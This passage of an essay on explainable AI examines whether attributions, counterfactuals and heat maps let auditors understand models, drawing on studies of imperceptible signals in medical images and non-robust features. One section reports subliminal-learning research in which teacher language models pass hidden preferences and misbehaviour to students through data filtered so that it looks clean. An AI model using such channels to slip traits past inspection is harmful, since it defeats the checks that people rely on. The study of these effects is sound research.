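*VARSHAP* (2025) traces the failure to SHAP's dependence on the model's behaviour far from the case and proposes a more local attribution based on variance. The plain gradient is as local as a method can be. It gives +1, −2 and +2 for the three models, which correctly describes their response to a very small change. But a gradient describes a model at only one point, and an auditor wants to know what happens at others.

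### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues developed a framework that also covers this problem. It applies to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, and addresses only whether an explanation gives people any information about the model beyond what the prediction gave them.

The framework starts from what the user already knows, represented by a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the model $f$. The user might know, for example, that the model is a decision tree. After seeing the prediction for a case $x_0$, the user can discard every function that would have predicted something else. After seeing the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$, the user can also discard every function that would have received a different explanation:

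$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation that only repeated the model's prediction would be perfectly faithful, but it would tell the reader nothing more about the model. Faithfulness alone therefore does not make an explanation useful.

An explanation also needs to exclude more than a few functions. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives the same output throughout each box, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A user who receives a gradient of zero at $x_0$ can exclude the trees with a cut exactly through $x_0$. But moving the cut slightly to one side produces a tree that the user can't exclude, and it agrees with the original tree on every other case the user is likely to meet.

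Günther and colleagues therefore require more. Draw a number of new inputs $S$ at random and list all the combinations of predictions that the functions in each set could give for them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that it shortens the list:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

If it never does, the explanation is uninformative, and seeing it doesn't rule out anything the model might have done on the new inputs. The paper's first version, from August 2025, used a different measure, based on how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The November 2026 revision adopted the definition above, which is easier to interpret and makes the negative results stronger.

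The results depend on what the user knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; polynomials of any degree | Differentiable functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the gradient changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
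| Anchor with some exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited steepness, if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

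The proof for gradients is short. Given any finite number of new inputs, with probability 1 none of them is $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. Inside that ball, we can change any function that agrees with the model's prediction at $x_0$ so that it also has the gradient the explanation reported. This leaves the function's predictions for the new inputs unchanged, so the explanation rules out none of those predictions.

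A tiny change to a model's output can greatly change its slope. The output of the model $t + 0.001\sin(5000t)$ never differs from that of Model A by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −4 and +6. An explanation that reported the slope at one point would be exactly right about that point but would badly misrepresent the effect of any noticeable change in $t$. LIME, which fits a line over a wider area, would smooth out this particular ripple.

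SHAP is less obviously vulnerable because it uses inputs from across the whole range. But the version the theorem covers compares the applicant with artificial inputs that keep at least one of the applicant's exact values, such as an income of £31,462.17. When features vary continuously, no other applicant shares such a value exactly. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore produce the required SHAP values through its outputs in thin slices around the applicant's values, and treat everyone else differently, as long as the average output stays the same. The theorem assumes continuous features. With yes-or-no answers, many applicants share the same values, so this step of the proof would fail.

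The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because SHAP meets the usual standard perfectly on such models, recovering each feature's own contribution exactly, relative to the average. However, it gives the height of that feature's curve at only one point, and if the curve can jump anywhere, we can't infer anything from that height about the next applicant. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained also adds up separate curves, but doctors could look at the whole curve for each feature.

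When two features always have equal values, SHAP still evaluates the model on inputs where they differ, although such inputs never occur. A model can behave arbitrarily on those inputs without changing any real prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that in this case SHAP is uninformative even for a simple class of functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid and average to zero. SHAP is informative for functions of this type when the data are spread over the whole grid.

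Counterfactuals and anchors become informative when they cover a region rather than a single input. If a counterfactual is the closest input with a different decision, then every closer input has the same decision as the applicant. In practice, the search procedures used to find counterfactuals don't guarantee the closest one, so the user learns only that one input has a different decision. An anchor with no exceptions likewise means the decision is the same throughout the region it describes. But anchors normally allow exceptions, and the theorem lets them fall anywhere in the region.

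Collecting more explanations does not help, because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each one within its own tiny region. The negative results therefore hold for any finite number of gradients, SHAP values, counterfactuals or non-overlapping anchors.

### How strict this standard is

An anchor that holds for 95% of the inputs it covers is uninformative by this definition if the model may be a tree of any depth, but it is still useful. If the rule is "large debts" and the prediction is a refusal, a randomly chosen applicant with large debts has a 95% chance of being refused. The definition covers only what the user can rule out with certainty, and the user can't rule out that the next ten applicants with large debts will all be exceptions.

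Ordinary accuracy tests would also fail this standard. If a model may be a tree of any depth, knowing its predictions for 10,000 people excludes nothing about its predictions for anyone else. The tests are still valuable because a random sample supports statistical conclusions about the rest of the population, without assuming that the model is smooth. Günther and colleagues recognise that users might draw similar high-probability conclusions from many explanations, but leave this to future research. A thousand heatmaps that all highlight snow could therefore still be evidence about the model, but their theorems show that inferring its behaviour from those heatmaps requires a further argument, and nobody has yet supplied a general one.

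The paper is also limited to tabular data, and the researchers accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs in code, where someone loses an hour to checking if an explanation is misleading. They are concerned with safety-critical and legal settings, where people rely on the explanation itself. There, the missing information cannot be supplied by better presentation or by an honest provider who computes every value exactly.

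### Trained models and worst cases

The theorems show that a rich class of models contains some that would mislead a reader, but not that training ever produces them. The proofs use strange functions, such as a credit model with thin slices around one applicant's income. Nobody builds models like that, and training might tend to produce much less erratic ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained models. They drew ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the decision threshold changes. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to it. These results address the objection more directly than another proof could, because the models were trained in the ordinary way. But the tests concern how a model responds to changes near the case, so an auditor who only wants to know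 what separates the case from the baseline can still use the attribution.

Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose decision changes again when the input moves slightly away from a counterfactual. They also mention that the gradients of ordinary image networks are often noisy, while those of networks trained to resist small disturbances are often readable. Both observations suggest that irregular behaviour is common in trained models but varies with the type of model and its training.

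Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested explanations of trained models for a different failure, which they call explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation works backwards from the output and credits features that merely correlate with it. To detect this, they added a misleading feature after training, so the model could not have learned to use it. In a task with six numerical features, they made one irrelevant feature follow the correct answer. In pictures of circles and squares, they put a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every square. In sentences that a model classified by the presence of "apple" or "banana", they usually inserted a word such as "peach" into the positive examples.

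They measured the result with an inversion score from 0 to 100%, which combines the explanation's reliance on outputs, $R$, with its faithfulness, $F$:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

For a neural network on the numerical task, adding the misleading feature raised the score from 25.7% to 42.3% for SHAP and from 26.8% to 43.6% for LIME. For the shapes, the score rose from 46.4% to 62.8% for SHAP and from 53.8% to 62.1% for LIME. On text, LIME's score rose only slightly, from 58.0% to 58.5%. A correction that lowers the score of features with unstable attributions reduced the average increase by only 1.8 percentage points.

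These figures are hard to interpret, because $R$ measures how closely a feature's attribution and the model's output change together when someone alters that feature. This pattern counts as a fault under this measure, but a perfect explanation would also show it. In the small loan model, for example, giving an applicant large debts lowers both the score and the SHAP value for debt by 0.40.

Another comparison avoids the problem, because on the numerical task Tan and colleagues knew which features mattered and could compare the attributions with the truth directly. Agreement fell by about 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points after they added the misleading feature, for example from 88.4% to 83.3% for SHAP on the neural network. But it also fell for Occlusion, from 91.3% to 86.5%. Occlusion masks a feature and records how much the output changes, so its scores can shift only if the model's outputs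 do. At least part of the fall probably occurred because the models did respond to the altered feature, which they had seen only as noise during training. This makes the experiment weaker evidence against the explanations than the size of the inversion scores suggests.

### What an auditor would need to know about the model

Günther and colleagues derive a requirement from the objection about worst cases. If training produces only smooth or simple models, the user can assume that the model belongs to a smaller class of functions, and the same explanations become informative. But someone has to establish separately that this particular model belongs to that class, because the explanation does not show it.

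The one-feature example shows how much smoothness is necessary. Suppose the slope of the model can change by at most $\beta$ for each unit of $t$. With a baseline of 0 and a case at 1, the attribution $a$ is the average slope between them, so it can't be far from the slope at the case:

$$|a-f'(1)|\le\int_0^1\beta(1-t)\,dt=\frac{\beta}{2}$$

If the attribution is 1 and $\beta$ is below 2, the slope at the case must be positive, so an applicant can conclude that a small increase will help. If $\beta$ is 6, the slope could be anything from −2 to +4. The smooth model $4t-3t^2$ has an attribution of 1, as Models A and B do, but its slope at the case is −2. Knowing that the model is smooth is therefore of little use without a value for $\beta$.

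The same limit determines how far a gradient applies. If the slope at the case is $g$, then moving $t$ in the direction that raises the output keeps the output above its starting value for any distance below $2|g|/\beta$. For $4t-3t^2$ at $t=1$, that distance is 2/3. Moving down from $t=1$ raises the output at first, but it returns to its starting value of 1 at $t=1/3$ and is lower below that point.

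A limit on steepness alone does not make gradients informative, because a function with gentle slopes everywhere can still change direction very quickly. The gradient also has to change slowly, though not everywhere. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider report the gradient, a radius $r$ around the case, and a limit $\delta$ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that adding the radius and limit makes gradients informative, even if the auditor otherwise knows only that the model is continuously differentiable and has limited steepness.

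An auditor can compute gradients at many points near a case and find them all similar, but the model's function could still bend sharply between those points. To rule this out, someone has to limit how fast the gradient can change, either by deriving the limit from the model's parameters or by building it into the design. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The resulting function is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the borders. For such a network, it would help to know how far the case is from the nearest border. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions made of linear pieces when the user knows where the pieces lie.

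For counterfactuals, a limit on how steeply the score can change is enough to extend the result to nearby cases, as long as the provider also reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, the counterfactual applicant would score 0.80, and the score can change by at most 3 for each unit of distance. Everyone within 0.30 / 3 = 0.1 of the counterfactual would then be approved, so a refused applicant who came that close to the suggested values could count on approval. Without the limit, the lender has guaranteed approval only to applicants who match those values exactly.

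The depth of a decision tree is the easiest property to check, because anyone with access to the tree can count its levels. But the theorem applies only to single trees. Gradient-boosted models add up hundreds of trees, and a sum of shallow trees can divide the inputs as finely as one deep tree. A limit on depth can also be too high to be useful. A tree with 3 levels has at most 8 outcomes, so an auditor could simply read it, while a tree with 20 levels can have 1,048,576. SHAP is informative for both, since any fixed limit satisfies the theorem, but the framework does not yet measure how much an auditor learns.

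## Predictive signals that people cannot perceive

The second premise of the audit argument is that an auditor who knows an explanation is faithful can also recognise the factor it reports. The students in the wolf experiment easily recognised the snow, but models also learn patterns that people cannot perceive.

Some signals are too faint for people to see. If one area of an X-ray is brighter than usual by one step on a scale of 256 grey levels, the network receives different numbers but the picture looks the same. A heatmap could mark the right area and a radiologist would still find nothing there. Researchers can sometimes edit an image to exaggerate such a signal until people can see it.

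Other signals are spread over the whole input, like the sepia tone that no selection of patches could convey. People notice sepia but would probably miss a slight difference in the grain of an X-ray.

A prediction can also rest on the sum of many weak factors. An auditor might see and name every factor and still not understand the decision, because each contributes so little to it.

### A thousand weak factors

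A hypothetical model sorts cases into two equally common classes using 1,000 measurements. Within each class, every measurement follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. Each measurement's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher in one class than in the other, and the classes are otherwise identical. For a single measurement, the two bell curves overlap almost completely. A person would have to compare about 800 cases from each class before the gap in its average was twice the size of a typical chance difference.

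The best way to use $k$ of these measurements is to add them up and see which class has the closer average total. Adding $k$ measurements multiplies the gap between the classes by $k$ but the spread within each class by only $\sqrt{k}$, because chance deviations partly cancel. The share of cases that the model gets right is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}(k)=\Phi\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

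where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its average.

| Measurements used | Cases classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% |
| 10 | 56.3% |
| 100 | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% |

All the measurements are equally useful here, so a list of the model's "top ten factors" would contain ten measurements that each classify 56% of cases correctly. Deleting those ten from the model would lower its accuracy only to 94.2%.

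A local explanation would do somewhat better, because it would list the ten measurements that are most unusual in the particular case. Their absolute SHAP values would still make up less than 4% of the total, and on average about four of the ten would point to the wrong class. Someone who saw only those ten would identify the class correctly about two-thirds of the time.

This example does not apply to every complex model. First, it depends heavily on the measurements being independent. If every pair of measurements had a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, the full model's accuracy would drop from 94% to 68%. Second, weak factors sometimes belong together. If 400 of the measurements described the texture of the same tissue, an explanation could add up their SHAP values and report texture as one factor, but only if somebody knew how to group them.

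### Race in X-rays and scans

Radiologists generally assume they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine datasets. Three contained about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients. The rest contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The table gives the AUCs for recognising Black patients.

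| Images | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The figure for hands is the least certain, because it comes from a dataset of only 691 images and another table in the paper gives it as 0.87.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary differences, such as build or common diseases, could explain the predictions. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density and age combined gave 0.61, recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. The image networks still scored about 0.94 on X-rays with no recorded abnormality. They scored 0.94 to 0.96 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information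 about bone density, although some bone may have remained visible.

However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the other tests suggest, unless the change in the training data made the network worse for some other reason.

These tests make it unlikely that any one of the factors explains the result, but they cannot rule out a combination of many. In the example with 1,000 measurements, each alone has an AUC of 0.53, and all together have an AUC of 0.99. By the same arithmetic, about 270 independent factors as weak as body mass index would be enough for an AUC of 0.98. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

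To locate the signal in the images, they filtered and cropped the chest X-rays from one dataset. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks recognised race with either filter. With the low-pass filter, their performance dropped substantially only once the images were badly degraded. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell the picture was an X-ray. Reducing the resolution to 160 × 160 pixels had little effect, and the networks did better than chance even with images of 4 × 4 pixels.

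For the cropping tests, the researchers divided each image into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. The signal was therefore repeated across the image.

Saliency maps did not show what the networks were using, because no region stood out consistently. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The highlighted regions probably contained part of the signal, though covering parts of an image can also disturb a network in other ways. An auditor could not tell from such a map that a diagnostic model had recognised the patient's race.

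The signal could also come partly from how hospitals take the images. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital still recognised race well, so differences between machines are not the whole explanation. But staff can change the settings from one patient to the next on the same machine. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the conditions under which X-rays are taken affect the networks' predictions of race, and that correcting for these conditions reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Image acquisition is therefore part of the answer, but these results do not show that it fully accounts for the predictions.

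Networks trained for other purposes contain the signal too. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network they had trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal features. It reached an AUC of 0.86, and a network trained to recognise individual patients reached 0.83.

This shows that information about race is available inside a diagnostic network, but the diagnosis need not depend on it. Gichoya and colleagues go further, writing that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They base this claim on earlier findings of unequal performance and acknowledge that their own study established no new disparities. Their warning about human oversight does not depend on the claim, because if a model did use race and made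 more mistakes with Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

### Beer, beans and knees

Race may leave some physical trace in an X-ray, but avoiding refried beans or beer should not. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided either one. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Because they had used more than 25,000 X-rays, the researchers did not think the results were mere chance, as Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports, but they also denied that knees contain hidden information about whether someone eats beans.

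The likely explanation is that the images reveal where and how they were taken. The X-rays came from several clinical centres, and ZME Science reports that the networks could identify the centre with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. Possible clues to the centre include the position of labels and the blacked-out areas that hide patients' details. Using the same collection of X-rays, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in a separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. If eating habits differed as well, a mark that identified the centre would also help predict who avoided beans.

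A network could also have predicted beer drinking from signs of a person's sex. If the men and women in the study differed in how often they drank beer, the network could have used real differences between their knees, and the equipment would then explain less of the result.

Correcting for these influences helped very little. When the researchers removed differences between sites or manufacturers, the networks detected other cues. The same networks could also predict the year of an X-ray without further training. However, Health Imaging reports that the researchers caution that detecting a variable does not prove that a network uses it for another task. Likewise, a network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis.

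Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* displays some of the study's saliency maps for the bean predictions. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls the maps spurious, which could mean either that they misrepresent the network or that they correctly mark something unrelated to beans.

The task was so absurd that nobody needed a map to doubt these predictions. The same cues would attract much less suspicion in a model that predicted how a patient's arthritis would develop, and they might predict it well, since outcomes differed between centres. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered parts of medical images to see what networks relied on, illustrates how hard a shortcut can be to detect. Masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, performance gave no such evidence, but the network could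 still have been using the wrong feature within the relevant part of the eye.

### Features that generalise although people cannot see them

The marks left by a clinical centre are accidents of data collection, but not all imperceptible signals are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that auditors would be wrong to reject every factor people cannot see.

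Ilyas and colleagues began with adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An altered image usually looks the same to people. The researchers proposed that the alterations change features that predict the label. Many others in the field had regarded the errors as a sign that networks learn meaningless quirks of their training data.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if it still does so after an adversary makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$ of small changes:

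$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. The total of the 1,000 weak measurements is an example. If an adversary lowers every measurement by 0.1 standard deviations, a typical member of the higher class ends up with the total of a typical member of the lower one, although no single measurement has changed noticeably.

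For the main experiment, the researchers took a picture of, for example, a dog and altered it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though people still saw a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network would have learned nothing useful.

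In one version, each new label was random, so a picture's visible content had almost no connection with its label. In another, the new label depended on the true class, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes in that version would call every real dog a cat.

| Training data | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
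| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would get about 10% right. The result with fixed labels is more impressive than the one with random labels, despite the lower accuracy, because the network got 43.7% of the test pictures right even though the visible features pointed to the wrong answer throughout training. With random labels, the alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new class. Gabriel Goh examined this possibility and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. It cannot so easily explain the success with fixed labels, where the visible features were misleading.

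Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. Methods that produce cleaner, more natural-looking explanations may simply hide the features that people would not understand. The researchers propose changing the training so that the model uses features people recognise.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because people could understand a true explanation that a model relies on fine texture they cannot see. That explanation might even prompt a useful investigation. But people could not judge from it whether the texture is a sound basis for the model's decisions, because it would not identify the texture or show how it relates to the outcome.

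### Artefacts and real patterns

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a feature that helps to classify new pictures is more than noise but may still not be a real property of the thing pictured. It could be an artefact, which is introduced by the processing method but can still predict well. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps a viewer locate the light source, although the scene contains no such shape. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight regularly gave him a visual migraine. During his time there, the jagged pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

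He also warns against assuming that whatever people cannot see is an artefact. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and some birds may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. The contrasts are real, and a researcher studying how these birds choose mates would be wrong to ignore them.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald found so far supports the claim that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the claim that emeralds are "grue", which means green before a certain future date or blue after it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped us to notice properties that were useful to our ancestors, which gives us some reason to trust our sense that green is the natural choice. As Buckner points out, this does not show that other properties are useless for prediction.

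He proposes three ways to separate artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could trace which design choices in a network produce which features, check whether very different methods find the same feature, and test whether changing the feature changes the outcome. For the first, he builds on Goh's distinction between two kinds of useful but fragile features. An "ensemble" combines many weak features that are sufficiently uncorrelated, like the total of the 1,000 measurements, and scientists might want to keep it. A "containment" mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one, so researchers could replace it with the useful part alone. Ilyas and colleagues argue that containments cannot explain their results, because a network trained on containments would not have generalised.

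Later experiments support the idea that there is more than one kind of imperceptible change. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that networks trained on the altered pictures could classify ordinary ones. To test whether a given alteration exploits a feature of the data or only a weakness of one network, they then trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. If the alteration also changes the predictions of these networks, it probably affects a feature that all of them learned. If it affects only the original network, the researchers call it an adversarial bug.

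When the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, those from a standard attack kept the wrong label about 95% of the time, while those designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Bugs were common among the weakest attacks, while stronger attacks mostly used features of the data. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale.

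Agreement between networks is helpful evidence that a feature exists outside the model, but it does not show that the feature is sound. Networks of one design, trained on one dataset, could share an artefact of that design. They could also all detect the position of a hospital's labels in the knee X-rays, which is a real property of the images but has nothing to do with diet. Buckner's proposal to change the feature and watch the outcome comes closer to testing soundness, but auditors would first have to know what the feature is.

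### Traits hidden in training data

Inspecting the training data for unwanted influences can fail for the same reason. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) on what they call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers trained to behave badly in a wide range of situations also passed on this behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

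Because few people can interpret a list of numbers, Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told the teacher, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded any that contained suspicious words. They then compared students trained on the remaining paraphrases with students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. Preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher in the first group, and preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The difference was less than 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

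Students picked up the teacher's preference even from text that contradicted it. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points over the neutral student's. The researchers looked for words that the biased teacher used more often and found very few. One was "wave", which appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, always in a suitable context. They acknowledge that no human systematically checked the paraphrases for meaning, so subtle differences could remain.

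The effect may also be less dependable than these figures suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied openly available models using LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The trait passed on most strongly when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as during training, but only 12.9% when it had none. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so it is unclear whether these findings apply to the models that Gisler and colleagues used.

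The numbers do contain a trace of the trait, but finding it requires running the models. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) identified the places in the training data where the teacher and the student would have predicted different text. Excluding those places from training stopped the trait from passing to the student. An inspector who has only the data cannot make that comparison. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

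## From where a model looks to what it responds to

To judge whether a factor is sound, an auditor has to know which property of the input it is. A heat map shows only where that property lies. Within the highlighted area, the model might be responding to brightness, the shape of an edge, a texture or a pattern too faint to see, and the auditor has to decide which.

Two very small models show how a map can be faithful without revealing what a model responds to. Each takes a patch of two pixels, the left with a brightness of 0.8 and the right 0.4, where 0 is black. The brightness model returns their average, which is 0.6. The contrast model returns 1.5 times their difference, which is also 0.6. Blacking out the patch lowers either output to 0, so a method that scores patches by masking them gives this one 0.6 for both models, and both scores are correct. But if both pixels had a brightness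 of 0.6, the brightness model would still return 0.6 and the contrast model would return 0. A map that scored each pixel separately would distinguish the two models, but in a real photograph the reader would have to infer a response to contrast from thousands of positive and negative scores.

### Where heat maps helped people and where they did not

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how much people learn from such maps. They recruited 1,150 participants online and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their checks. Participants had to predict an image classifier's answers, because the researchers reasoned that anyone who understands a model's rule can apply it to new pictures.

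Each person did one task in three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Six groups also saw heat maps while studying, with a different attribution method for each group, but nobody saw maps while predicting. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier.

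The first task used wolves and huskies again, with a classifier that relied on the background. Another used a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape. The last used red foxes and kit foxes, with a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the wolves and the foxes, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so participants could not succeed only by recognising the animal. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

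| Task | Without maps | With the best maps | Methods that clearly helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | 61.6% | 82.5% | 3 of 6 |
| Two leaf families | 75.2% | 85.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0 of 6 |

The wolf result is better evidence than the original snow experiment, because separate groups did the task with and without maps. The leaf result shows that people can also learn a new rule from maps, but no method helped with the foxes.

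Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for this. The first was that the maps were less faithful for the foxes, but the usual measure of faithfulness did not show this, and on the other two tasks some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The second was that the maps were too complicated, but they were about as complicated as those for the other tasks. The third was that the highlighted parts of the two animals look too much alike. If a map marks the ears, people still do not know whether the classifier responds to how pointed they are or how broad they are at the base. Using a standard measure of how similar two images look to people, they found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike. For the foxes, the similarity was high with every method.

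This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across three tasks. Only the fox task combined very similar regions with useless maps, so something else about that task could be responsible. For example, the network's mistakes may not have followed a rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures. No group was told which property of the ears or snout mattered, though that would have tested the idea directly.

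### What readers supply themselves

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that clinicians fill this gap with what they expect to see. Doctors who find a familiar sign of disease in the highlighted area assume that the model used it too. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

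*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes how this could happen with skin cancer. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious structure there, they will conclude that the diagnosis rests on that structure, although the map does not show this. The same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which can predict melanoma in a collection of photographs. If the area contains nothing of medical interest, the dermatologist cannot tell what the model used.

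Doctors ran into that last difficulty with electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* describes a network that predicted patients' sex from these recordings, which doctors do not know how to do. They had no familiar sign to look for, and after studying the heat maps they could not name any medically meaningful part of the heartbeat that the network consistently reacted to. Each recording lasted ten seconds and contained many heartbeats, so the highlighting may have spread across them and made the task harder than necessary. The researchers suggest combining the beats into a single typical one.

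Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that explanations may help to describe a model in general but not to check a single decision. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that this applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In a health record, each feature already has a name, so a doctor who learns that a prediction rests on body mass index and blood glucose can start to consider whether that makes sense. The reply is fair, but a named feature can still stand in for something else, as asthma stood in for intensive care in the pneumonia records, and the reader may then supply the wrong reason for its effect.

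*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Colin's co-authors, draws two possible remedies from the experiment. The first is to train models to rely on what people rely on. Fel reports that training networks to imitate human explanations also made them more accurate. The second is to leave the model unchanged and look for explanation methods that identify which property it responds to as well as where it looks.

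### Testing concepts that someone has proposed

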